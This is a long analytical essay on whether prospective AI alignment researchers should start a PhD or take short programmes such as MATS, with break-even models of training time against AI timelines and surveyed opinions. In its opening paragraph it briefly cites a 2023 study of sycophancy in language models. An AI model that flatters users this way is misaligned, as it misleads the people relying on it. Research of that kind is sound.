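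Short programmes depend on experienced researchers to act as mentors. In the 2024 survey, 72% of alumni called mentorship the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value. The mentors who helped least were mostly those with little time or little mentoring experience. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* features a 2023 paper on sycophancy in language models that Meg Tong, a MATS participant, co-wrote. The last name on the paper is Ethan Perez, who trained through a PhD supported by Open Philanthropy and went on to supervise MATS research.

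### Many people take both routes

MATS has no degree requirement, but many participants arrive with graduate training. Among the alumni who answered the 2024 survey, the highest qualification was a PhD for 20%, a master's degree for 40% and a bachelor's degree for 40%. In the winter of 2023–24, 48% of the 63 participants were studying for a degree, some of them for a doctorate.

Some participants used MATS to find a subject for their PhD. One had gone back to Imperial College and was trying to turn an idea from the programme into a thesis project. Others left or paused a PhD to take a job. One alumnus planned to leave a PhD "for the foreseeable future" to join an alignment team at Anthropic.

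Johannes Treutlein did both in the other order, taking part in MATS in summer 2022 and then beginning his doctorate at CHAI. Open Philanthropy had chosen him for its last class of PhD fellows a few months before he joined MATS. In 2024, about three years before he was due to finish his doctorate, he began working on alignment at Anthropic, according to MATS. Both schemes can count him as a success, but his case doesn't show that the full PhD was necessary. He brings the number of Open Philanthropy fellows known to have worked mainly on safety to at least six.

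Other short programmes are meant for people who already have a PhD. PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) pairs researchers from other sciences, typically with a PhD or more, with alignment mentors. Its 2024 fellowship lasted three months. One fellow moved from biomedical research to studying how language models represent concepts. Another, Yevgeny Liokumovich, was already an assistant professor at Toronto and may go on to supervise PhD students in AI safety. Three months were enough for people like him to change subject because they had already learned to do research in another field.

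In August 2026 MATS announced a longer programme, a residency of 6 to 24 months for up to 30 experienced researchers a year. One of its tracks is a two-year research post for people who want an alternative to a PhD or a postdoc. MATS said it was offering the residency because problems such as overseeing AI systems whose work people can no longer review often take years of sustained effort. The first residents start in early 2027, so those who choose the two-year post will finish in early 2029.

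## Calculating whether long training pays off before a deadline

A student who starts a five-year PhD next autumn will finish in 2032, about three years after MATS's first two-year residents. The wait is worthwhile only if the PhD makes the student a good enough researcher, and how good they need to be depends on how long their research will matter. The calculation below illustrates this trade-off with assumed inputs and is not a published estimate.

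### A known deadline

Suppose first that everyone knows the deadline for useful research, and that it falls D years after training starts. A PhD takes L years. The student produces p units of useful alignment research a year before graduating and q units a year afterwards, so the total by the deadline is

pL + q(D − L)

Someone else spends half a year in a short programme and then produces r units a year, for a total of

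r(D − 0.5)

The comparison depends only on the ratio q/r, so the size of a unit doesn't matter. The PhD pays off if q/r is above the break-even ratio, where the two totals are equal.

If students on a five-year PhD get 30% as much done each year as they will after graduating (p = 0.3q), the PhD total is q(D − 3.5) and the break-even ratio is (D − 0.5)/(D − 3.5). With 20 years until the deadline, the PhD has to make a researcher about 1.2 times as productive as the short programme would. The ratio rises to about 1.7 with eight years, the time from autumn 2018 to late 2026.

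A student who started in 2018 expecting 20 years before the deadline, but got eight, needed a noticeably larger benefit from the degree, though not an absurd one. The required benefit grows faster for people who started later. If the deadline fell this month, the required ratio would be 2.2 for someone who started in 2020. Someone who started in 2022 would not have graduated, and their student research would have to be good enough to imply a ratio of 2.9.

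### An uncertain deadline

Nobody knows the deadline. A simple way to allow for this is to assume a constant yearly risk, h, that it arrives if it has not already. The half-life, 0.693/h, is the time by which there is a 50% chance that the deadline has arrived. If the half-life is ten years, there is a 25% chance that the deadline is more than 20 years away.

The chance that the deadline is still ahead when the student graduates is S = e^(−hL). Multiplying each year's output by the chance that it comes in time, and adding up the years, gives an expected total for the PhD of

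[p(1 − S) + qS]/h

and for the short programme of

r·e^(−0.5h)/h

The h in both denominators cancels. The table gives the break-even ratio for a five-year PhD at three levels of output during the PhD.

| Half-life | Chance the deadline comes before graduation | Ratio if p = 0 | Ratio if p = 0.3q | Ratio if p = 0.6q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 16% | 1.17 | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| 10 years | 29% | 1.37 | 1.22 | 1.09 |
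| 5 years | 50% | 1.87 | 1.44 | 1.17 |
| 3 years | 69% | 2.83 | 1.71 | 1.23 |

Uncertainty about the deadline strengthens the case for a PhD. If the deadline were certain to fall in five years, the student would graduate on the day it arrived, and the ratio would be 3.0 for p = 0.3q. With a half-life of five years, the ratio is 1.44, because there is a 50% chance that the deadline comes after graduation and some chance that it comes decades after. People who treat a median as a fixed date therefore underestimate the value of long training.

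Ord made the same point about his own plans in his essay for Forethought. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so a five-year project, such as a book, keeps 80% of its value. In the formula, S = 0.8 gives a break-even ratio of about 1.14.

In the forum post *How should my timelines influence my career choice?*, a master's student in Amsterdam asked whether to become an engineer instead of taking a PhD. The student put even odds on human-level AI within 15 years. A half-life of 15 years gives almost the same result as before, 1.14, so that forecast alone was a weak reason to give up the PhD.

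The formula is less useful when the half-life is very short. With a half-life of one year, the student has a 97% chance of not graduating in time, so the quality of the eventual graduate hardly matters and the choice depends almost entirely on who would get more done in the next year or two. The formula also ignores retirement, but this makes little difference except at long half-lives. Ending both careers after 40 years would raise the figure for a 20-year half-life from 1.11 to 1.15.

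### Why output during the PhD matters so much

With a half-life of three years, 69% of the research time a person can expect before the deadline falls in the first five years. The formula therefore gives a weight of 69% to p, the student's output during training, and 31% to q, their output afterwards. To break even, a student who does no alignment research until graduation has to become 2.83 times as productive as the short-programme researcher, while one who works at 60% of full output throughout training has to become only 1.23 times as productive. With a half-life of 20 years, the same change in p lowers the ratio from 1.17 to 1.05, a difference that would be hard to notice in practice.

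The calculation can therefore differ greatly between two students on the same course. Leike's 2016 plan, which left safety work for the last year or two, puts p close to zero for most of the degree. The plan had little downside when deadlines seemed decades away, but it loses the most value when they get closer. Collin Burns, who published influential work in his second year, had a high p.

*Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023), by Alex Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, used a Metaculus forecast that gave a 9% chance that AGI had already arrived and a 41% chance that it was more than six years away. If work after AGI is worthless, delaying a career by six years leaves 41/91 of its value, or 45%. The delay is worth it if it slightly more than doubles the person's impact.

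This is the formula above with p = 0. Lawsen added that a PhD is closer to an entry-level research job than to more years of school, apart from the early classes in American programmes. With the same 45% and p = 0.3q, the requirement falls from 2.2 to about 1.6. He also thought personal fit mattered much more than any of this.

The formula overstates the value of the short programme because it assumes that graduates produce r from the day they finish. Lawsen pointed out that people who skip the PhD also spend their first couple of years learning the basics. If they produced only half of r until the end of the second year, the ratio for a three-year half-life would fall from 1.71 to 1.46. PhD students, however, may lack the resources they need for experiments. In *Why you shouldn't do a PhD*, a former student describes regularly dropping research ideas for lack of computing power. This constraint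 lowers p most for research on the largest models.

### "In ten years" and "within ten years"

A common argument for doing a PhD is that if transformative AI is ten years away, a student can train for five years and do research for five. In one online exchange, a critic objected that people who say this have usually heard a forecast of AI *within* ten years, which might mean nine years or one. The critic argued that someone who believes such a forecast should start research as soon as possible.

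The critic was right that the two forecasts differ, but the difference can help either side. It depends on what "within" means.

| Meaning of the forecast | Ratio if p = 0 | Ratio if p = 0.3q |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly ten years from now | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Certainly within ten years, with every date equally likely | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| Even odds within ten years, with a constant yearly risk | 1.4 | 1.2 |

The PhD does badly in the middle row because the deadline can come early but never late. In the bottom row the deadline can also come late, and the gains from the late cases outweigh the losses from the early ones. The critic's own example, a half-life of ten years, is the interpretation most favourable to the PhD.

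Another participant replied that research doesn't have to be useful in every possible future. If a PhD made someone's research three times as good, doing that research for half as long could be better. A threefold gain would be enough in every case in the table except the one where arrival within ten years is certain and the student does no alignment research before graduating.

But nobody in the exchange had measured the gain. The argument for a number as high as three was that a small share of researchers produce much of the best work. If so, a few exceptional graduates could greatly raise the average while the typical student gained much less, and some of those few would have been exceptional without a PhD. The participant who suggested the number also thought people worried about AI should not take PhDs unless the research contributed directly to alignment. With p = 0 and a three-year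 half-life, even a threefold gain would barely make up for the time spent on the PhD.

### How long students take and how many finish

Five years is optimistic for an American computer science PhD. The median graduate took 5.7 years from the start of the doctoral programme and 6.8 from the start of graduate school, according to the 2024 table *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex*. The table comes from the US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, which surveys everyone who completes a research doctorate. The longer figure includes earlier master's degrees and any gap before the doctorate, so it is the better figure to use for a student who needs a master's first.

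In the wider field of computer and information sciences, the median time from starting graduate school to completing a PhD fell from 7.8 years in 2018 to 7 years in 2023, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025). Fewer than 10% of people who completed PhDs between 2004 and 2012 had done so within five years of entering graduate school (Computing Research Association, *Time to Degree in Computing*, 2014).

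These figures leave out students who never finished. In a study of students who began in the 1990s, 41.5% of computer and information sciences students had a PhD after ten years, the lowest share of any field CRA lists. A quarter had left within two years, and half within ten. The study covered only 17 computing programmes, and the dot-com boom gave those students unusually good reasons to leave. Across all subjects, slides from the Council of Graduate Schools (2008) show 23% of students finishing by the fifth year and 57% by the tenth.

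No newer national completion rate for computing seems to exist. Stony Brook University's *Computer Science PhD* reports that 58.7% of its students graduate within eight years. The rate may be higher in the departments most Open Philanthropy fellows attended. The University of California's central office (UCOP, 2014) attributes most of a systemwide rise in completion to its three largest doctoral campuses, including Berkeley.

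The next table starts from a five-year PhD with p = 0.3q and changes one input at a time. The rows on leaving assume that 40% of students drop out after two years, which is close to Stony Brook's rate.

| Change | Ratio, 10-year half-life | Ratio, 3-year half-life |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.22 | 1.71 |
| PhD takes 5.7 years | 1.25 | 1.83 |
| PhD takes 6.8 years | 1.31 | 2.00 |
| 40% drop out, then do alignment research at the short-programme rate | 1.25 | 1.79 |
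| 40% drop out and leave alignment | 1.96 | 2.50 |
| 5% of people on both routes leave alignment each year | 1.38 | 1.85 |
| 50% of PhD graduates work on alignment, against 80% from the short programme | 1.75 | 1.96 |

A programme loses little when students drop out and go to work on alignment, but a lot when students or graduates leave the field. At a half-life of ten years, what people do after the PhD matters far more than whether it takes five years or nearly seven.

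The rows on staying in alignment are guesses, since nobody has published good figures on how long people from either route stay. The 80% is close to what MATS reports for its alumni, and the 50% is an assumption. Only one of the 15 traced Open Philanthropy fellows now works mainly on safety, but few of them had planned to. The 50% is probably too low for students already committed to alignment, and may be too high for promising machine learning students with a general interest in the future of AI.

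If people leave both routes at a steady rate, the effect is the same as a closer deadline, because each year of research becomes less likely to happen. For someone facing a deadline with a half-life of ten years, a 5% yearly chance of leaving the field shortens the effective half-life to 5.7 years.

### What the option to leave is worth

Leike had pointed out that students can leave a PhD early. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* applies this to people whose AI timelines shorten, but warns that leaving could upset a supervisor and make life harder for other safety researchers.

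To estimate the value of being able to leave early, suppose the deadline is equally likely to come after six years or after 20, and people find out which after two. Let q be 1.5r, and p again 0.3q. A student who always finishes can expect to produce the equivalent of 14.25 years of work by a short-programme researcher. One who leaves after the second year if the deadline is close can expect to produce 14.8. The option to leave therefore adds about seven months of research and lowers the break-even ratio of q to r from 1.32 to 1.23.

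People on the short route can also change course. They can expect 12.5 years' worth if they never go back to university, but 14.4 if they can start a PhD after two years should the deadline turn out to be far away. In this example, being able to start a PhD late is worth more than being able to leave one early, and it removes most of the PhD route's advantage. Lawsen argued, however, that a PhD is easier to drop out of than to get into, which would make the option to leave early more reliable.

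Both options also depend on getting news in time to switch. Lawsen acknowledged that someone who shortens their forecast because AGI has just arrived can no longer switch, while someone who learns that AGI is further away can still do so. This favours acting early as if the deadline were close.

### Choosing the timeline in which work counts most

The calculation so far gives a year of research the same value whenever it happens. Several writers argue that people should plan for the future in which their work would make the most difference, even if another future is more likely.

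Ryan Kidd's *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* (2023) turned this calculation into an exercise. Readers estimate the probability of AGI in 2027, 2032 and 2042, make the best plan for each date, and estimate how much each plan would reduce the risk. They then multiply each plan's risk reduction by the probability of its date and follow the plan with the highest product. Kidd was worried about people with little research experience who became convinced of short timelines and dropped everything for work they weren't ready to do.

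The exercise can lead to the wrong plan if followed literally, because it ignores how each plan does on the other dates. Suppose AGI has a 40% chance of arriving in 2027 and a 30% chance of arriving on each of two later dates, the second being 2042. A short programme would achieve 3 units by 2027 and 4 by either later date, while a PhD would achieve nothing by 2027, 3 units by the second date and 5 by 2042. Kidd's exercise multiplies what a plan achieves by the probability of its target date, which gives 1.2 for the short programme, aimed at 2027, and 1.5 for the PhD, aimed at 2042. The PhD therefore scores higher, but across all three dates its expected value is only 2.4 units, compared with 3.6 for the short programme. Kidd allowed for some blending of plans, as the squiggle in the title indicates.

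*Planning 80000 hours at the plausible end of the world* compares the expected value of rushing with that of investing in slower work. In its example, rushing achieves 5 if timelines are short and 2 if they are medium, while slower work achieves 0 if they are short and 50 if they are medium. At even odds the expected values are 3.5 and 25, and rushing wins only if the chance of short timelines is above about 91%. The essay acknowledges that the numbers are made up, and the result depends entirely on the 50. A PhD is much more likely to double someone's output than to multiply it by 25. If it doubled output, slower work would achieve 4 instead of 50, and rushing would win whenever the chance of short timelines was above about 29%.

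The argument can also favour speed. A reader who replied to Lawsen expected the AI safety community to still be growing by 10 to 20% a year, or more, when the danger arrived, so each person's work would count for less as more people joined. The reader also repeated Ord's point that some research has to happen in sequence. If work loses value at 10% a year, the break-even ratio for a ten-year half-life rises from 1.22 to 1.52. At 20% it is 1.77, higher than the original ratio for a three-year half-life.

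*Timelines to what?* (2026), by a Coefficient Giving staff member, works through a similar problem for a two-year master's degree in public policy that makes someone 40% more effective. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, the degree leaves five years of better work instead of seven ordinary years, and the two are worth the same. The essay then replaces the single date with an estimate of when the important decisions about AI will happen, with 15% of their importance before 2029 and 40% after 2036. Under this estimate, taking the degree is better than skipping it. Finally, the essay counts work before 2029 three times as heavily as work in the following eight years, and work after 2036 a third as heavily. This raises the share before 2029 to 44% and makes skipping the degree clearly better.

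The PhD formula can also use those weights. For a five-year PhD starting in January 2027, with p = 0.3q, the break-even ratio is about 1.26 when only the importance of the decisions is weighted, and 1.57 with the extra weighting. The essay took the threefold weight from a survey that asked a slightly different question, and conceded that the weight might be totally wrong.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) agrees that short timelines make direct work on preventing an AI takeover more valuable, but mainly for experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once. People deciding whether to begin a PhD usually aren't in that group. For funders, the paper argues that the same work is most valuable if full automation of AI research is closer to ten years away than two, because money takes time to spend well and slower progress might let funders hire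 AI researchers that are under human control. A student and the foundation paying the stipend could therefore share the same forecasts but want to plan for different dates.

### Late work, mentoring and AI labour

Research done shortly before the deadline may be worth more, according to Ord's argument about nearsightedness. *"Endgame safety" for AGI* lists this among the bad arguments for putting off safety research, but Lawsen counted it in favour of the PhD. If the deadline is eight years away and work in the last three years counts double, the break-even ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4. The growth of the field has the opposite effect, and nobody has good enough estimates to say which effect is larger.

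The formulas also treat each researcher as working alone. A research lead can raise other people's output by steering them away from projects that will fail. With a half-life of five years, the PhD needs a ratio of 1.44. A graduate whose own output only matches a short-programme researcher's would reach that ratio by making three contributors each 15% more productive. Lawsen thought leads could become more valuable as the field grew, since most newcomers would need direction. This benefit counts in the PhD's favour only to the extent that people can't learn to lead without one.

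AI might replace junior researchers before it replaces research leads. Suppose the deadline is eight years away, but in two years AI can do everything a contributor does. The short-programme researcher then gets a year and a half of useful work. The PhD student does two years of research as a student, contributes nothing for the next three, and still has three years as a lead, perhaps directing many AI workers. On those assumptions, the PhD is clearly the better choice. But they require that for six years AI can carry out experiments but not choose them, and that the short-programme researcher doesn't learn to lead in that time. The AI Futures Project's latest forecast suggests that such a long gap between the two AI abilities is unlikely.

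## The case for and against starting a PhD now

Many American universities are taking PhD applications this month for the autumn of 2027. A student admitted then will probably finish in 2032 or 2033. Whether the PhD is worth starting depends largely on how much it improves the student's research, which nobody has measured. Since 2023, people in AI safety have argued about this mostly from their own experience, in forum posts and replies.

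### Learning to judge research ideas

*More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, by Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, makes the fullest case for the degree. It mainly gives the opinions of Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI. He doesn't think most people in AI safety need a PhD, and he expects a future contributor to learn faster as an engineer on a good team. His argument is about research leads, who need to judge which ideas deserve months of effort.

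Gleave thinks people learn to judge research ideas by proposing their own and finding out whether they were any good. Testing an idea by experiment can easily take six months, but an experienced mentor can often tell at once whether it is promising and explain why. A student who brings a supervisor one idea a week therefore gets about 25 opinions in the time an independent researcher takes to test one. The student can also learn how other professors, postdocs and senior students judge research, and will eventually start to disagree with them.

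Gleave considers the usual alternatives much worse for this purpose. Independent researchers tend to work alone, and few experienced people have time to help them, though he thinks most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week. Companies and safety nonprofits often assign new staff to someone else's research agenda. A PhD student has three to five years of funding and, with a relaxed supervisor, can try two or more ambitious lines of research.

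Gleave concedes that a PhD does little to teach students whether a result matters for safety. He also thinks an engineering job at a top safety nonprofit is probably better than a PhD in a low-ranked department where nobody works on safety. Becoming a research lead takes about five years, so he calls the path unattractive for anyone who expects transformative AI within that time, and much better for someone who expects to have ten years.

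Readers of *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* disputed how good PhD training is. One thought many PhDs teach obscure writing and bad methods, and sometimes reward fraud. This reader argued that almost any other job would be better preparation for research than a PhD without an honest and capable supervisor. Gleave agreed that applicants should question a supervisor's current students before accepting a place. But he said that even a mediocre PhD teaches people to include a baseline, repeat experiments with different random seeds and report confidence intervals, which he often found missing from AI safety research by people without such training.

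He had also seen plenty of students with flawed supervisors become good researchers, though he admitted that the admissions process might explain much of their success. The same doubt applies to the common argument that a PhD is worthwhile because the vast majority of research leads have one. Universities admit people who already show promise, and most of today's leads trained when there were few other routes into research.

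Another reader, who had a PhD in cognitive psychology and neuroscience, guessed that students spend less than 1% of their working time developing and evaluating research programmes. In a five-year PhD, that would be less than three weeks. The guess is probably far too low for students who choose their own projects, but it may be about right for those hired to work on a professor's grant.

### Personal fit and the option to apply

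Alex Lawsen, an 80,000 Hours adviser, wrote *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* in reply to people who based the decision on forecast dates. He argued that fit matters more than median forecasts. A good supervisor and a suitable subject can affect someone's work more than a few years' delay.

One reader objected that forecast timelines had shortened, so the best number of PhD students had probably fallen and people should need to be a better fit than before. Lawsen doubted that a community should plan careers by first deciding how many people should take each path. But the reader's point also applies to individuals. If delay halves the value of a career, a student should take a PhD only if it would make their work more than twice as valuable. So even if fit matters more than timelines on average, timelines can still decide the question for many people.

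In late 2024, Bilal Chughtai's *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* made the more modest recommendation that junior researchers consider applying if they had finished a programme such as MATS and had no firm plans. Applying would take between a few days and a few weeks and cost about $80 per university, and they could wait until the following September to decide whether to go. Chughtai had himself applied while unsure whether he wanted a PhD. He stayed unsure for much of the next year, and although he gradually became keener, he still thought he might not do one.

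The option to start a PhD is worth more when new information about AI arrives quickly. Someone who applies this month can watch AI develop for another nine months before deciding whether to start. If they don't apply now, they will usually have to wait until autumn 2028 to start. The AI Futures Project thinks a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, so by September an applicant should know more about whether that forecast is right.

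Applying takes little effort only for people who already have a research record, though. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, getting into a top-20 programme probably requires something like a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference. Applicants also need references. One of Chughtai's readers, with two weeks left to apply, asked two chatbots how long an application would take and got estimates of 37 to 59 hours. Other readers thought this was far too high and that getting reference letters was the hard part. The first reader asked for three letters and decided to apply after two referees quickly agreed.

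### The case against

*Why you shouldn't do a PhD* was written by a former student who began a PhD in technical AI safety in Germany and left. PhDs take three to seven years, depending on the country, a long commitment for someone who thinks timelines may be short. Students often work alone and may see their supervisor, who may not be an expert in their subject, once a week. They can wait months to learn whether a project has worked, and the author thinks the experience makes many of them unhappy.

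Gleave also assumes that a PhD student meets a supervisor about once a week, but he compares that student with an independent researcher who has no mentor. The former PhD student compares the PhD with a job in a team, where an employee talks to a manager more often. Both can be right, and the better choice depends on which of these jobs someone can get. Gleave replied to the concern about unhappiness that much of the strain comes from open-ended research itself, and that independent researchers may suffer as much.

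The former student also thinks most academic papers on AI safety change nothing outside academia. Company researchers hear about urgent problems first and can deploy solutions. Machine learning employers value evidence of good work more than a degree, and the former student points out that the people leading interpretability research at Google and Anthropic don't have graduate degrees.

In the discussion of Gleave's essay, one participant offered to bet that companies would train many more alignment researchers than universities would. Another had joined OpenAI without any degree, after teaching themselves machine learning and publishing papers, but warned readers not to generalise from their unusual case. A PhD is still necessary for a professorship and can help in government, where Chughtai thinks employers care more about credentials than start-ups do.

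In *Why you shouldn't do a PhD*, the best argument for doing one is that the place might otherwise have gone to someone with no interest in safety, so a student who takes it adds a person to the field. A nonprofit that turns down one safety researcher, by contrast, will probably hire another. One reader added that a PhD is the easiest source of research funding for anyone who doesn't yet have one, and that students can attend short fellowships during the PhD.

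Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a researcher at Anthropic, was more worried about time. In *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, Sohl-Dickstein (2025) told an audience at MIT about a graduate student who expected artificial general intelligence in about three years. Later in the same conversation, the student described plans to finish a PhD in a couple of years, take a postdoc and then look for a faculty job. Sohl-Dickstein thought people who believed such a forecast should use it to plan their lives as well as to talk over beers.

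He warned that a student could work extremely hard on a project for two years, and that anyone starting it then could finish in three days with a better model. He therefore recommended focused projects in fairly large teams. He disliked this conclusion because it discourages open-ended exploration, the part of a PhD that Gleave values most. He didn't tell students to leave, but wanted them to use their training to study how AI models think. He also acknowledged that tenured professors might still exist centuries from now.

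### Studying frontier models from a university

PhD students rarely have the computing power to train the largest models, and companies don't usually let outsiders examine the internal workings of their best ones. When a reader of *Why you shouldn't do a PhD* asked how much this mattered, its author called computing power a "medium-sized deal". Academics can try an idea on a model with about seven billion parameters, but somebody with a bigger budget then has to like the result enough to test it at scale. Interpretability, benchmarks and attempts to provoke bad behaviour are less affected, because researchers can do them without training a frontier model.

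Lawsen noted that PhD students' limited access to frontier models makes short timelines worse for them. If transformative AI comes soon, it will probably resemble a scaled-up version of today's best systems, so research on those systems will matter most, and university students have less access to them than other researchers do. If it comes later and depends on a new method, access to today's frontier models matters less and the student also has more time.

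*Should You Apply for a PhD in AI (2025-26)?* warns applicants that a larger model may solve their research problem, or make it irrelevant, halfway through the degree. It recommends problems that should stay relevant, including evaluation and safety. This is encouraging for alignment students, though work on the weaknesses of a particular model can go out of date as quickly as any other research.

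Phillip Isola, who supervises AI students at MIT, writes in *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI* (2026) that people arguably have more influence if they do their research in public than in secret at a company. Other people can certainly build on published alignment research. To students who fear that an AI will do their work better next year, Isola replies that next year's AI may depend on what they do now. This is only partly reassuring for someone worried about rapid progress, because it applies equally to research that makes AI more capable.

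### What 80,000 Hours now tells people

In July 2023, 80,000 Hours published a new career review of technical AI safety research. It called a PhD "practically the default if you want to be a research lead", but added that contributors could also move up into that role. Like Lawsen, whose post it cited, it told readers that the decision didn't depend much on timelines. Its main reasons were that differences in fit usually matter more than the delay, that students can do useful research during a PhD, and that they can drop out fairly easily if they learn that time is short.

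The version online in August 2026 gives the same advice in almost the same words. 80,000 Hours has updated other parts, for instance by adding research on controlling AI systems that may be unsafe, but the PhD section still describes transformative AI as plausible "by the end of the 2030s".

80,000 Hours had become more urgent elsewhere. In April 2025 it announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that it would concentrate on helping the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well, and said AGI might arrive by 2030. It suggested that readers consider work that would produce results sooner, but did not mention PhDs. The same month its co-founder, Todd, published an article on whether readers should quit their jobs to work on AI risk.

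After January 2026, 80,000 Hours changed "by 2030" to "within the next decade". It now considers arrival between 2030 and 2035 more likely than arrival by 2030, but gives neither period more than a 50% chance. Someone who starts a PhD next autumn would graduate in the middle of the more likely period. A student who reads only the career review will get a more relaxed impression than the organisation's forecast supports.

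Todd came closest to resolving this in May 2026, although he didn't discuss PhDs. In the interview *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice* (Qureshi, 2026), he described three possible futures. In the first, companies automate AI research within a couple of years. In the second, bottlenecks delay this until the early 2030s. In the third, current methods stop working well and progress may stall for decades.

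Todd thought each person's work might count for more in the first future, because the world would be least prepared. But young people can do little about that future, and they improve quickly with experience. He compared a new graduate with someone who has spent ten years rising through government and might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much. He concluded that young people should generally plan for the second future, while established people can concentrate on the first.

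This argument supports building skills, but it may not justify a PhD. If companies automate AI research in the early 2030s, a student who starts in 2027 will graduate at about the same time. A PhD is also very unlikely to make anyone 10 times as useful. Todd recommended much shorter training to listeners of 80,000 Hours: an introductory course, conversations with people in the field, a portfolio project, and applications for jobs or for fellowships lasting three months to two years. Anyone who got no offers could spend a year or two learning a useful skill and then try again.

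In another podcast, SuperDataScience's *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era*, Todd said that nobody could find really solid ground and that people should keep moving to whatever work was the bottleneck in AI at the time. He estimated that about a thousand people did technical AI safety research, and that the number was growing by 30 or 40% a year. At 35%, there would be about six thousand by 2032, when PhD students who start next autumn will begin to graduate. Each new researcher would then matter less, unless the field was short of leaders.

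### What AI agents do to junior researchers

METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI, and AI systems can now do much of the work that PhD students used to learn on. In *AI is breaking the academic sorting machine* (2026), the software performance expert Daniel Lemire wrote that someone who isn't a high-level mathematician can use AI to produce the equivalent of a good mathematics thesis in a few weeks. If he is right, a thesis no longer shows an employer that its author can do research.

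AI is weaker at deciding what the research means. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested recent models and found them weak at picking out key findings. Deciding what matters is a large part of a research lead's job.

In the short run, AI agents make good judgement more valuable. Todd said software engineers using them felt busier because the agents wrote more code than people could review. He expected tasks that only people could do to become more valuable until AI could do nearly everything. Chu's *In an AI era, PhDs will be more important than ever* (2026) likewise argues that governments and companies will prize trustworthy people who can keep up with AI and direct it.

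People who already have that judgement benefit first. Sohl-Dickstein expected the best few per cent in any job to be in enormous demand for a period, before demand fell to almost nothing. Todd thought many organisations would employ more managers and perhaps fewer junior workers. These are predictions, and companies and nonprofits still recruit newcomers to alignment, often through fellowships that don't require a PhD.

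University supervisors are raising their expectations too. *PhD Resources*, a guide for people considering a PhD, tells applicants that small changes to models and slightly better benchmark scores are no longer enough. Emory University asked Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham, an economist who describes himself as an optimist, a question about research and teaching assistants. In *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?* (2026), he pointed out that anyone who takes the question seriously must also ask it about graduate students and professors.

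Mathematicians are having the same argument sooner because AI has already solved many of their problems. In Proofs and Prompts' *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026), Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says PhD students keep hearing that they should leave while they still can, but he expects people to keep earning a living from mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *Recommendations on the use of AI for PhD students and supervisors* (2026), a group of geometers tells students that mathematicians must decide which questions are important and remain the only judges of whether a result is interesting. Their view of what people should do doesn't show that people will judge better than AI. Alignment has a more practical reason to keep people involved, because relying on an AI system's assessment of its own safety is dangerous if nobody knows whether the system is trustworthy.

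Isola expects human experts to matter for a long time, especially if AI becomes more intelligent than people. He also thinks people will need about as many hours to master a subject as before, whatever the technology. This supports learning a subject properly, but it also suggests a risk in starting a PhD now. If AI improves every few months and people still need five years to become experts, those who start now may finish after AI has matched their expertise.

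Students may also learn less if AI does the work for them. Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026), in *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, examined the dissertations of nearly all US science and engineering PhD graduates from 2019 to 2026. They found no AI-generated writing before 2023, but detected it in 29% of dissertations from 2026. Fewer than 5% of that year's dissertations disclosed any use of AI. Graduates whose dissertations contained AI writing were less likely to go into academic research, and more likely to join industry, than others from the same programme and year. AI use may not have caused this, since students already planning to leave academia had less reason to polish their own prose.

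How much alignment students learn from working with AI agents depends on which parts of the work they hand over. Gleave valued mentors partly because experiments took so long. If an agent can run a six-month experiment in a week, students can test their own hunches almost as often as they see a supervisor, and learn faster than he did. They can also do this outside a university, so agents may help people without PhDs catch up. But students who also let the agent choose the experiment and explain the result get little practice at the judgement they came to learn.

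### Where the two sides differ

People who disagree about PhDs often agree about what the training is like but disagree about the yearly risk that it will come too late. Todd cited a forecast by Jack Clark of Anthropic that gives a 60% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028. If human research stopped being useful at that point, the chance of it still being useful would halve about every two years, and a PhD would have to make someone roughly twice as productive as a short programme would to be worth it. On Toby Ord's forecast, making them about 14% more productive than the short programme would be enough.

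Nobody knows whether a PhD improves judgement by 14% or 100%. Comparing PhD graduates with everyone else won't answer the question, because universities select their students. Chughtai's advice may produce a better comparison, between people who applied, received good offers and chose a PhD, and people who did the same but chose a job. A funder could follow both groups and ask experienced researchers to rate their project ideas after two years and again after five, without knowing who had started a PhD. The groups would still differ in their reasons for choosing, but both would have met the standard for admission.

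Clark's date is a deadline only if people stop contributing once AI does most of the research. Todd described an economic model from Epoch AI in which wages rise about tenfold and then crash if AI learns to do every task, but keep rising if 1% of tasks always remain for people. Alignment could work similarly. If people still have to choose the questions and check the answers, a researcher who graduates in 2032 could direct far more work than any research lead can today. But if AI takes over those tasks by 2030, a student who starts next autumn would have about three years to contribute, all before graduating.
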